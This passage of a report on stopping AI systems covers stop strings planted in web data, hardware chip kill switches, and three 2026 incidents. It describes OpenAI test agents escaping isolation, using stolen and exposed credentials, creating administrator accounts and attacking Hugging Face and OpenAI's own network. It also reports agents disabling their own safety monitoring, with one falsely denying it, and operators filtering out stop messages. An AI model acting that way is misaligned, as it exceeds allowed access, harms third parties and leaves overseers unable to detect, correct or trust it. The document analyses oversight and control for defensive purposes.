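A signal that stops harmless agents is useful to anyone who wants to disrupt them. *ShutdownMod*, the set of shutdown tests described in the previous section, counts it as a failure when an agent obeys a stop request hidden in its data, whereas KILLBENCH counts much the same behaviour as a success. The model receives similar text in both cases and cannot reliably tell a worried website owner from a saboteur. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025), a security benchmark, lists premature task termination among the denial-of-service attacks on agents.

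Claude had a public stop signal of this kind for a time. Anthropic published a test string that made the model's service end a response with a refusal, so developers could check how their software handled refusals. According to Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, anyone who could get the string into text that Claude would read could halt its work. If the application kept the string in its conversation history, every later request also failed until someone removed it. Olejnik points out that a document containing such a string could end an automated review before any checks had run. A company could therefore use a stop signal to keep a review from finding a flaw.

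In March 2026 a Wikipedia editor tried the string on TomWikiAssist, a Claude agent that had been writing articles against the site's rules. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* calls the string a known countermeasure. The agent's own account, clawtom's *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), describes sessions ending without an error message whenever a scheduled program fetched the talk page where the editor had left the string. It took twelve hours to find the cause. Gizmodo reports that the kill switch didn't work. Both reports could be true if the string ended the scheduled sessions but left others running. The agent did go on to publish complaints about its treatment, including one, quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, that it could no longer reply on the talk page. Wikipedia's ban, an internal control on its own site, ended the agent's contributions.

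The agent's operator had the software replace the string before the text reached the model. By May 2026 Anthropic had changed its service so that the string no longer had this effect. The change blocked the attack but also removed the only signal that website owners could use against Claude without having to persuade the model.

### Relying on the target's cooperation

An operator who expects stop messages can filter them out without knowing their wording. Lee and Park tested an attacker who uses a second language model to remove suspicious text from each page before the agent reads it. With this filter, the agent collected personal information in 79% of runs. The filter made processing a page about three times slower and 32% more expensive. That might deter someone who wants to copy millions of pages, but not someone who wants one staff list.

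Lee and Park respond by disguising the email addresses as an attack, so that the filter deletes them along with the warning. Human visitors still see the correct addresses because their browsers reassemble them. The agent's success rate then fell to 8%. However, this defence only protects the website's data and no longer stops the agent, which can move on to the next university.

Better security may also make stop messages from outsiders less effective. Criminals hijack agents by hiding instructions in web pages, so developers have good reason to train models to ignore such instructions. Some of the newer models in *ShutdownMod* already ignored nearly all hidden stop requests. Even a fully corrigible agent, which never resists its operator, would have no duty to follow instructions on a stranger's web page.

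Digital signatures could let an agent recognise a genuine stop request from a trusted body. But the operator would have to install the signature check in the harness and agree to obey valid requests, which turns the signal into an internal kill switch with an outside trigger. An honest company might accept this for an agent that could stray onto other people's servers, but someone using an agent to steal a staff list would leave the check out.

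The messages are most likely to help against careless operators who have not prepared for them. The forged command and AutoGuard each stopped more than half of the ordinary agents' runs on average, and adding a message to a sensitive page takes little effort. The university could add one to its directory, but it should also put the directory behind a login, which works whether or not the agent cooperates.

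## Switches in the hardware: chips and data centres

A hardware switch, like a login, works whether or not the agent cooperates. Language models run on specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and a model cannot resist once its processor has stopped. Forzani (2026) points out in *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* that software safeguards operate in the same layer as the models they constrain, so a capable enough model may get around them. For example, the file-deleting agent could rewrite its own harness if it had an administrator's password, but it could not change the wiring of a chip.

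### A chip that needs a licence to run

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a chip with a built-in stop in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). Every high-performance data-centre chip would contain a security module that blocked the chip unless its firmware (its built-in operating software) was up to date and, where the rules required one, it held a current operating licence. CNAS mainly wanted to enforce American export controls. A chip smuggled to a banned buyer would stop working once its licence expired. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues described a similar design, in which a regulator periodically renews a signed certificate on the chip. They thought such remote enforcement might be warranted only if the expected harm from AI was extremely high.

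Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) sets out the procedure for a version in firmware:

1. The regulator writes a licence, a small file that names one chip, a number of clock cycles and a licence number.
2. The regulator signs the file with a private key. The chip's firmware holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one.
3. The chip checks the signature, its own name and whether it has used this licence before.
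4. If everything is in order, the chip records the licence as used, adds the cycles to its meter and counts down as it works.
5. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

A chip that runs at 1.5 billion cycles a second would need a licence for about 130 trillion cycles to work for a day. As *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains, each check on the licence blocks a different kind of cheating. The signature stops owners from writing their own licences, the chip's name stops them from using one licence on many chips, and the licence number stops them from using it twice. These checks don't help if someone can tamper with the meter that counts cycles. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), the chip needs no internet connection, because its operator can bring in the licence on physical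 media.

The regulator stops a chip by not renewing its licence, so the licence works as a dead man's switch. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) explains that an ordinary stop command would not be enough because nobody can reliably send one to a shielded, offline chip in an unknown place.

### Thousands of switches on one chip

A firmware licence is the quickest to introduce, but an attacker with physical access to the chip has to defeat only one mechanism. Petrie's later design therefore spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block performs a simple but essential task, such as sending data left or right, and stops when its allowance runs out. The allowance is zero whenever the chip powers on. To raise it, the block generates a random number and sends that number, usually through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises the chip's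 use. The authoriser signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature. An old licence doesn't work because the block has since generated a new number.

The blocks take up little room. The circuit that checks signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, which Petrie converts to roughly 40,000 transistors per block. Nvidia's H100 processor has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use

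10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5% of the chip.

An attacker usually needs to succeed only once, but on a chip with many blocks they must disable every one. Someone who could disable a block without damage 99% of the time would still leave about 100 working on a chip with 10,000 blocks, and each of those would spoil the chip's calculations. Attackers can edit circuits with an ion beam, but the features of modern AI chips are too small for most of these tools to resolve.

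In case someone breaks the cryptography, Petrie also suggests combining several kinds of block on one chip. One kind uses no cryptography. It shares 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, and each licence reveals 50 of them. After 100 licences, or about five years, an eavesdropper would know at most half of the bits and would have to guess around 25 of the 50 in the next licence. That would take about 34 million guesses, or about a year if the block waits a second after each one.

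In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review that rates twenty hardware mechanisms, Ansari (2026) doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for each block. A block also needs protection against voltage glitches, which can make a circuit skip a check, and against attackers who read secrets from its power use. Such attackers are less of a danger to Petrie's main design, which keeps no secret on the chip. Blocks three times as large would still take up only 1.5% of an H100 in total, so the extra design work is probably a greater obstacle than the space.

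The strength of protection needed depends on the attacker. Ansari thinks that features of existing chips, such as signed firmware, could in principle stop companies that want to avoid a licence fee. A state with a specialised laboratory could probably take apart and alter a single chip, but not thousands. It would be more dangerous for the state to plant a flaw during design or manufacture, because this would affect a whole production run. Ansari therefore recommends chips on which tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find, as in nuclear inspections, rather than tamper-proof chips.

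### How quickly a licence takes effect

A regulator who refuses to renew a licence must wait for the current one to expire. The table shows the worst case for an agent that deletes fifty records a second.

| Length of licence | Records deleted before the chip stops |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3,000 |
| 1 hour | 180,000 |
| 1 day | 4,320,000 |
| 3 days | 12,960,000 |

Short licences stop a system sooner, but they also halt chips in authorised use whenever the network fails. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that owners have time to restore the connection or deliver the licences another way. Licences that long stop an agent too slowly to replace suspending its harness. They are better suited to stopping stolen chips or a large AI project that a regulator wants to end. Petrie's stated aim is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more.

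### The Princeton trigger

Forzani's design, from an undergraduate thesis at Princeton University, works much faster because it responds to a command. When a trusted monitor outside the system decides that the AI must stop, it sends a 64-byte message. A small module on the GPU scans the data that the chip writes to memory, at a point hidden from both the operating system and the model. When the message appears, the module checks it against a secret key stored on the chip and against a counter that prevents anyone from replaying an old message. If the message passes both checks, the module disables or throttles the processor. No software can reach the module to switch it off.

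Forzani implemented the module for two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, in the hardware description that engineers use to make circuits. In tests, it accepted genuine messages, rejected replayed ones, and switched the processor off and on as intended. The cryptographic part would take up less than a millionth of a GPU's area. Checking a message took about 1,376 clock cycles, or 1.4 microseconds at a billion cycles a second. The tests did not include an attack on a manufactured chip.

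Delivering the message is the weak point. Forzani tried hiding it in ordinary sentences, using a language model's numerical representation of their meaning to encode the 64 bytes. But the sentences were unusual enough for a statistical test to detect, and the program that decodes them leaves a recognisable pattern of activity on the chip. A model that detected either might try to keep the message from reaching the module, and the chip would then keep running. With a licence, by contrast, blocking the message eventually stops the chip. Forzani's design also differs from Petrie's main design in that a thief who extracted the stored key could forge stop commands.

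Shutting down a chip completely also halts everything else running on it. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) therefore look for ways to slow AI work by degrees. They simulated Nvidia's A100 processor and restricted its cache, a small, fast memory on the chip. Cutting the cache's capacity to an eighth slowed the main calculation for reading a prompt by up to 80% but hardly affected the one for writing the answer. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly slowed the writing calculation but hardly affected the reading one. A regulator would need both restrictions to slow both reading and writing.

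Throttling, like a speed limit in the harness, gives people more time to intervene. If the file-deleting agent writes a separate request for each record and a technician has to reach a manager first, an 80% cut in speed reduces the loss from 15,250 records to 3,050. But if one request names an entire folder, slowing the model makes almost no difference. Ma and Forzani leave the detection of harmful behaviour to others.

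### Finding the right data centre

Until chips contain kill switches, AI systems have to be shut down at the data-centre level. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* reports no technological hurdles to data-centre controls, but puts hardware-enabled controls on chips in its lowest category, for measures that lack even working prototypes.

The authorities first have to know where the chips are. They can follow shipments from the makers, require owners to keep chips in registered data centres, and inspect those centres. A server could also help to verify a chip's location. In a method Ansari describes, the server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than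 a million dollars over several years.

Even with a map of the chips, investigators would have to work out which ones are running a rogue system. They might trace its network address, or look for watermarks and other signs of AI-written text, but *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* warns that the search could be effectively impossible. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior security officials advising the American president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Establishing who was behind the attack emerged as a key need. Shutting down the wrong data centre would harm its customers without stopping the attack.

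A switch built into data-centre chips would not reach copies of an AI system running on ordinary computers. No register lists those computers, and their owners may not know what they are running. Shutting down nearly all the copies may also achieve little. If the authorities remove 99% of 10,000 copies and the remaining 100 double in number every day, there will be 12,800 after a week.

For this reason, the most useful measures are those taken before the system spreads. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests strict identity checks at the services a rogue system would need, such as cloud providers, online banks and freelance marketplaces. People could also find and fix weaknesses in computer networks, and build automatic cut-outs into stock markets and power grids to limit the damage.

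### RAND's options against a system that has spread

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, which Vermeer (2025) wrote for RAND, examines three last resorts. To be included, an option had to work worldwide, and the United States had to be able, at least in theory, to use it alone and at short notice.

The most drastic option is to explode nuclear warheads in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics on the ground. One explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take around 150 explosions. Even then, the effect on computers is uncertain. A metal-clad building without windows weakens the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may be similarly shielded. The pulse would also cripple the power and communications that people would need to fight the AI, and other nuclear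 states could mistake the explosions for a first strike.

Shutting down the internet would hinder copies from spreading and coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

| Target | What would have to happen | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Routing between networks | Nearly all of the largest network operators withdraw their routes at once | Most of them are probably outside the United States |
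| The system that translates website names into numeric addresses | All 12 operators of its root servers shut them down | An AI could use the numeric addresses directly |
| Exchange points and undersea cables | Crews disconnect them physically | There are more than 1,000 exchanges and 600 cables, besides private links and satellites |

Vermeer considers the attack on website names the most feasible, since nine of the 12 operators have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in allied countries. Most name lookups would fail after about a day, when stored records expired. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and the main groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but some would take other routes. None of these measures removes any copies of the AI, and people would have to search for them without the internet.

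The remaining option is to fight the rogue system with narrower AI programs. One kind would copy itself and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and another would delete the rogue AI from infected machines. Vermeer considers both speculative and warns that they might also get out of control.

None of the three options is likely to be reliable, so Vermeer emphasises prevention and plans that governments agree on before a crisis. This conclusion applies to a catastrophic system that has already spread around the world. Where people can identify the data centres involved, Vermeer expects cutting their power would usually be better.

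### Chips already sold and reluctant makers

Adding a switch to new chips leaves existing ones without it. Petrie concedes that new hardware takes years to design and make, and longer still to replace what is already in use. Rapid growth in AI computing could partly offset this delay by reducing the old chips' share of capacity. In 2025 *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* cited a forecast of a tenfold increase in two years. If capacity grew at that rate after makers began to add switches, chips without one would account for a tenth of the total two years later. That would make it harder to train the largest models in secret, but a tenth of the world's AI chips could still run a great many copies of an existing model. As a quicker first step, CNAS suggests using a firmware update to install a simple licence on chips awaiting export.

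Chip makers may also refuse to build a switch. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require much less, only that makers help verify where advanced chips are. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, still called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". The evidence is thin, because Foster co-sponsors the bill and Nvidia put nothing in writing, but it suggests that the industry's objection is not purely technical. CNAS proposes giving makers that add security features assured access to export markets.

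### Who holds the keys

Whoever controls the licences can stop every chip that depends on them. Sastry and colleagues warn that criminals or even a misaligned AI system might take over such a mechanism to disable computing infrastructure. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks how to prevent a misaligned AI from using an off switch against other AI systems. Attackers who stole the keys could issue unlimited licences, and the chips would stop for good if they destroyed every copy of the keys. Petrie's remedies include backups in several places, different keys for different batches of chips, and a rule that several parties must sign each licence.

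The number of signatures involves a trade-off. Suppose five governments each hold one key:

| Signatures needed for a licence | Keys a thief must steal to forge one | Governments that must refuse to stop the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

If all five governments have to sign, forgery is hardest, but any one of them can shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Sastry and colleagues likewise note that vetoes over large training runs spread power in one sense and concentrate it in another. Requiring three signatures is a reasonable compromise, but countries without a key would still depend on the five that have one. Ansari considers this a political problem that better engineering cannot solve, and expects many states to reject a switch that a foreign power can use against them. In response to a related worry about surveillance, CNAS says that licences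 require neither secret monitoring nor a back door. That is true, but a government can abuse a licence openly by refusing to renew it.

### False alarms

A switch that stops chips by mistake could interrupt a hospital's computers. *5G CATS* (2026), a design against chip smuggling, shows why the response to an error matters. The chip must answer timed challenges over a 5G radio link, and even a legitimate chip misses about one in a thousand. At that rate, it has a 63% chance of missing at least one of its next 1,000 challenges. Under an older design, PowerCATS, a single late answer could lead the chip to destroy the key it needs to start up, so most legitimate chips would soon be useless.

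*5G CATS* never destroys the key. Each correct answer gives the chip a short lease, and if the lease expires, the chip halts until its next correct answer. The system flags a chip as suspicious only if it misses nine or more of 1,000 challenges, which would happen to an honest chip in about one in a million sets of 1,000. This figure assumes that misses are independent, but a broken radio mast would cause every chip nearby to miss many in a row. Anyone who jammed the signal could also halt a whole data centre until the link returned.

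Ansari describes a milder penalty from another RAND report, under which a chip without a valid licence runs at 1% of its normal performance. At that speed, a hospital's appointment list might stay available, but a small rogue program could also keep running.

### Models that need few chips

A hardware switch is much less useful if a dangerous model can run on a few ordinary chips. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that reaching a given level of ability takes less computing power each year. They reply that the most capable models will probably still need the most chips, so new dangers would appear first in large data centres, where controls can apply. People could then use the computing power they control to defend against models that run elsewhere. This gives society some time, but an older model could still be dangerous once it can run on a personal computer.

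Training is also becoming less centralised. Ansari cites start-ups that trained models of up to ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on computers spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. Such a network has no central point where a regulator could stop it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* leaves open how widely a model can spread before an off switch becomes infeasible, and gives the public release of a model's weights as a possible threshold.

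### What is ready now

Ansari sorts the hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table lists the ones that matter most for a kill switch.

| Rating | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud providers suspend accounts; inspectors visit data centres; authorities monitor power use |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Locating chips by signal delay; a register of chips |
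| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Embedded off-switches; remote disablement; meters on the chip |
| Speculative | No clear way to build it | Joint control of training runs by several parties |

Ansari's review predates Forzani's thesis by six days, so its ratings don't account for the Princeton module. A tested circuit design brings that kind of switch closer, but a manufacturer would still have to build it into a commercial chip and let attackers try to defeat it. Most of the rated mechanisms target training, whereas a kill switch has to stop a model that is already running. *Beyond Training* (2026) applies the same scale to twenty mechanisms for running models and finds direct or near-direct hardware counterparts for twelve.

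CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop secure chips of this kind, and Ansari cites a further four years for them to become widespread. If work began in earnest now, the switches would be common between 2032 and 2034. Only a few companies, in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, can now make the most advanced chips, so a handful of governments could require a switch in nearly all of them. That may be harder by 2032, because China is investing heavily in its own production, and its chips would include a switch only if its government agreed.

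For now, the most practical way to stop an AI system through its hardware is for a cloud provider to suspend the customer's account. Providers do this routinely, but it doesn't affect chips that a company keeps in its own building, and a suspended customer can try another provider in a country with looser rules.

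## Three episodes of 2026: a model withdrawn, an intrusion halted, monitoring weakened

Chips with built-in switches are still years away, so the people who stopped AI systems in the summer of 2026 used existing methods. In June, Anthropic withdrew two models on the American government's orders. In July, the company Hugging Face shut a large group of hostile AI agents out of its servers. The agents belonged to OpenAI. In October, OpenAI disclosed that other agents had weakened its safety monitoring.

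### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. According to Perez, it was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted, and only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use it.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down, according to an Axios report that Perez cites. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone late that Friday, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

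Anthropic could not limit the shutdown to the users the order covered, because the order defined them by nationality and Anthropic could not sort users that way. A model service can suspend an account or block a country's network addresses, but neither method identifies a user's nationality. The order covered, for example, a French engineer in Chicago but not an American student in Paris. A guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), tells AI developers to consider whether they now need controls that establish nationality. A company cannot build such controls in ninety minutes, so it has to prepare in advance if it wants to be able to stop only part of a service.

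The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The government disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

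Anthropic trained a new filter to block the bypass, and the government had begun to loosen its restrictions on Mythos 5 by 26 June, according to a New York Times report that Perez cites. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary wrote on 30 June that Anthropic no longer needed an export licence for either model. Anthropic announced the same day, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, that it would begin restoring access on 1 July. As with an emergency stop on a machine, lifting the order and restarting the service were separate steps.

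The withdrawal shows that a government can quickly have a model taken out of service when one cooperative company controls access to it. The order would have achieved much less if other people had held copies of the weights. The withdrawal also hurt customers. If the file-clearing agent had run on Fable 5, it would have stopped that evening, perhaps halfway through a database change. American cyber-defenders lost Mythos 5 too, although the order was not aimed at them.

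### The warnings before the July intrusion

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The models worked as agents in isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet. They escaped through flaws in shared software, then used exposed credentials and further flaws to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to Perez, an independent investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and 700 had joined the attack.

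OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists several earlier warnings.

| Warning | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of incident response did not learn how significant this was | The agents' work continued |
| 27 June: a monitoring tool reported suspicious activity on the research network | Staff traced it to the security test and advised that stopping the test was unnecessary | The test continued |
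| 5 July: staff found that agents had taken control of a shared server | OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it | Security tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July: the monitoring tool reported unusual use of credentials | Staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours later | OpenAI had blocked new runs by 20 July |

The warning on 27 June, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, is the most telling. The monitoring tool worked, staff identified the source, and OpenAI had full control of the test. A faster switch would have made no difference because nobody decided to use one. The response on 5 July was much stronger, but it closed only the routes that staff knew about, and the agents were back on the internet by 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

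OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. It also says that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI used the incident itself to improve the monitor. An alert would also have needed a better response than the one on 27 June.

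The agents seem to have been trying to finish their tasks. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the problems the agents discussed with each other. In the laboratory experiments on shutdown scripts, agents also worked around controls to complete unfinished work. Some of OpenAI's agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join. But none of them alerted a human, according to a letter to OpenAI from Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress and one of the incident's sharpest critics (Casar, 2026).

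### Who stopped the agents and who identified them

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the intrusion with an AI system that sorts security alerts. Its staff then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. The company later recovered records of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July (Schneier, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). The agents were inside its systems for about two and a half days before the company cut their access on 13 July (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*).

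In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its servers. The credit is fair, but the defenders also had some luck. METR (2026) describes the attack as winding down after many of the agents' test runs ended on 12 July. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so it cannot have ended those runs to stop it.

Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own servers but could not reach the harness that ran them. Between 13 and 19 July, agents went on to attack OpenAI's internal network. The alert that finally led staff to stop the test came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and they began stopping it at 17:37. In between, the agents gained administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets.

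Hugging Face learned whose agents they were a week after it cut access. When it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

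Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack records with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. Defenders who expect to trace an agent quickly need to have a model they can use for this ready before an attack begins.

OpenAI also had trouble finding everything it needed to stop. By 23 July staff reported that all work involving the research model and closely related models had ended, but on 29 July OpenAI shut down another version from the same family that had been running with little traffic. A developer that loses track of a version of its own model for six days would struggle to prove in an emergency that it had stopped every copy.

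Most of this account comes from the company responsible. Casar complains that OpenAI withheld the agents' logs and gave the outside investigators only six days of supervised access. They could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, so they did not independently check the later attack on OpenAI's own network or the company's response.

### Thirty minutes to verify an alert

OpenAI published a new procedure on 26 August. Its monitoring should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. If they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

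The new rule's most useful change is to make a pause the default when a severe alert is unresolved. In June, staff let the test continue unless they saw a reason to stop it. The procedure still depends on classifying the alert correctly, and the 27 June warning might not have counted as severe.

The rule is fast compared with OpenAI's response in July but slow compared with the agents. Hugging Face's records cover about 108 hours, so the agents averaged

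17,600 ÷ 108 ≈ 163 actions an hour.

If OpenAI used both half-hours in full, agents working at that pace would take about 160 more actions before the pause. A pause within an hour would still have been early enough to prevent some of the damage on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03, so staff would have had to pause the test by 13:03, and the agents did not read the stored secrets until 14:43. Goryachev (2026) points out in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* that OpenAI has given no figure for the total time from alert to stopped agent. Staff who decide to pause still have to find and halt every run.

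OpenAI is also developing a tool to stop all tests of a given type at once, and a system that ends a test if staff do not respond to a page. The second would act as a dead man's switch, which could help if everyone able to stop an agent were asleep. The company says its end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures" for severe cases.

OpenAI repeated the plan in a letter to Congress. Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) confirms that the letter describes work on automated shutdown, but does not mention the 30-minute window. Goryachev attributes the window to the letter, although OpenAI had already published it in August. The letter's date is slightly uncertain, because Casar dates the response to 31 August, while The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) gives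 2 September, citing Casar's office.

Automatic shutdown would save the time people take to decide, which was the longest delay in the summer. But it would stop legitimate work whenever the monitor raised a false alarm, and it would do nothing if the monitor missed a real problem.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October, OpenAI disclosed two recent cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but that the company had no satisfying explanation.

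Something similar could happen with the file-clearing agent. Suppose its owner tells it to free disk space and remove anything that slows the servers. The program that records its deletions takes up space and slows the servers a little, so the agent might turn it off without meaning to hide its actions. The technician would then see no alert when the agent started deleting the customer records.

If the motive was innocent, developers could train agents to read instructions more narrowly. The motive makes little difference to a kill switch, however, because a monitor that an agent has turned off for any reason cannot report a harmful act, and without that report OpenAI's 30-minute procedure would not begin. The July agents could have caused the same problem, because the secrets they read included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

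A company can reduce this risk by running the monitor under an account the agent cannot use and by treating a gap in the monitor's records as an alert. Asking the agent what happened is a poor substitute, because the agent's denial in this case was false and agents have also given false reports in laboratory experiments.

In his September letter, Casar asked about reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected during tests, and wrote that no OpenAI document had confirmed or denied them. The reports may concern earlier cases than those in the October disclosure, which were recent.

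### Revoking an agent's credentials

A company that runs agents on another developer's model cannot shut down the model. As Goryachev explains, the company can revoke the agents' credentials and take them offline within its own systems. Vendors such as the maker of Agent Kill Switch sell this as a kill switch. The maker itself claims that the block holds against an agent that tries to evade it, and the July incident gives buyers good reason to test that claim.

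When OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials on 5 July, the agents found other ways to get access, collecting credentials that strangers had accidentally exposed on the internet and creating accounts of their own. On 20 July OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made. A product that blocks only the credentials a company has issued would have missed both the exposed credentials and the accounts the agents created.

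Hugging Face was in a better position because it ran the service that accepted the credentials and could refuse a stolen password whoever was using it. OpenAI could withdraw only the credentials it knew its agents had. A buyer can check for the same weakness by letting a test agent create a second account, triggering the switch, and then trying to log in with that account.

### Where the five steps held and failed

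The table applies the five steps from harm to safe state to the withdrawal and to both sides of the July incident.

| Step | Withdrawal of the two models | Intrusion, at Hugging Face | Intrusion, at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the harm | Held: researchers reported a weakness, though Anthropic disputed any harm | Held, but the agents had about two and a half days inside | Partly held: an alert came on 27 June, but staff did not see where the activity could lead |
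| Decide to stop | Held, on disputed evidence | Held | Failed on 27 June; slow on 19 July |
| Get the command to the system | Held: one company controlled access | Failed: nobody there knew whose agents they were | Held once staff gave the order |
| Halt the system | Held, but for every user | Held only on its own servers | Slow: another version of the model ran until 29 July |
| Reach a safe state | Held, at the cost of interrupting customers' work | Held after staff rebuilt servers and replaced credentials | Slow: staff had to remove the agents' accounts and rebuild a cluster |

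The October cases damaged the detection step, on which all the others depend. OpenAI did eventually find out, so detection did not fail completely.

Hugging Face's staff were willing to stop the agents but had no access to the harness, and OpenAI did not use its access in time. An emergency contact shared between AI developers and the companies their agents can reach would have helped Hugging Face more than any new switch. It would work only if developers could recognise their own agents from a victim's records. OpenAI might have recognised its agents on 16 July from the server name that Hugging Face's investigation found.

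### What Perez's 1,213 incidents add

Few harmful AI systems attract as much attention as these did. Nothing stopped the system in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents that Perez kept. For each incident, the two language models from rival laboratories recorded what stopped the system and who did it or, if nothing did, whether anything could have. Perez fixed the coding rules in advance, which prevents a researcher from adjusting the categories to suit the results.

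Among cases where a stop was possible but did not happen, those involving harms such as deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores mostly lacked clear authority to order one, while those involving vehicles, robots and agents mostly lacked the technical capacity. OpenAI's part in the July incident does not fit this pattern. The system consisted of agents, but OpenAI had both the authority and the technical means to stop them on 27 June. It did not do so because it had not concluded that the evidence justified a stop. One case cannot overturn a pattern drawn from hundreds, but it suggests that developers who give agents better off switches will also need rules on when to use them.

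Perez also found that stops became more likely as systems became more autonomous. This need not conflict with the finding that the technical capacity to stop agents was lacking, which covers only cases where no stop happened. Perhaps people also find it easier to recognise that a robot needs stopping than that a biased scoring system does.

Using two models guards against the quirks of either one, and using rival laboratories' models should limit any leniency towards a developer's own products. But language models learn from much of the same text, so both may misread a report in the same way, and their agreement does not prove them right. Checking a random sample against human coders' work would reveal some of these shared mistakes.

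The reports may also be incomplete. A news story may appear before a website removes the deepfake it describes, and a model that reads only the story would record no stop. If this happened in a tenth of the 970 cases, the share without a stop would fall from 80% to 72%, which is still high. The findings on what was missing are less certain, because the models had to infer what could have happened in these systems from reports alone.

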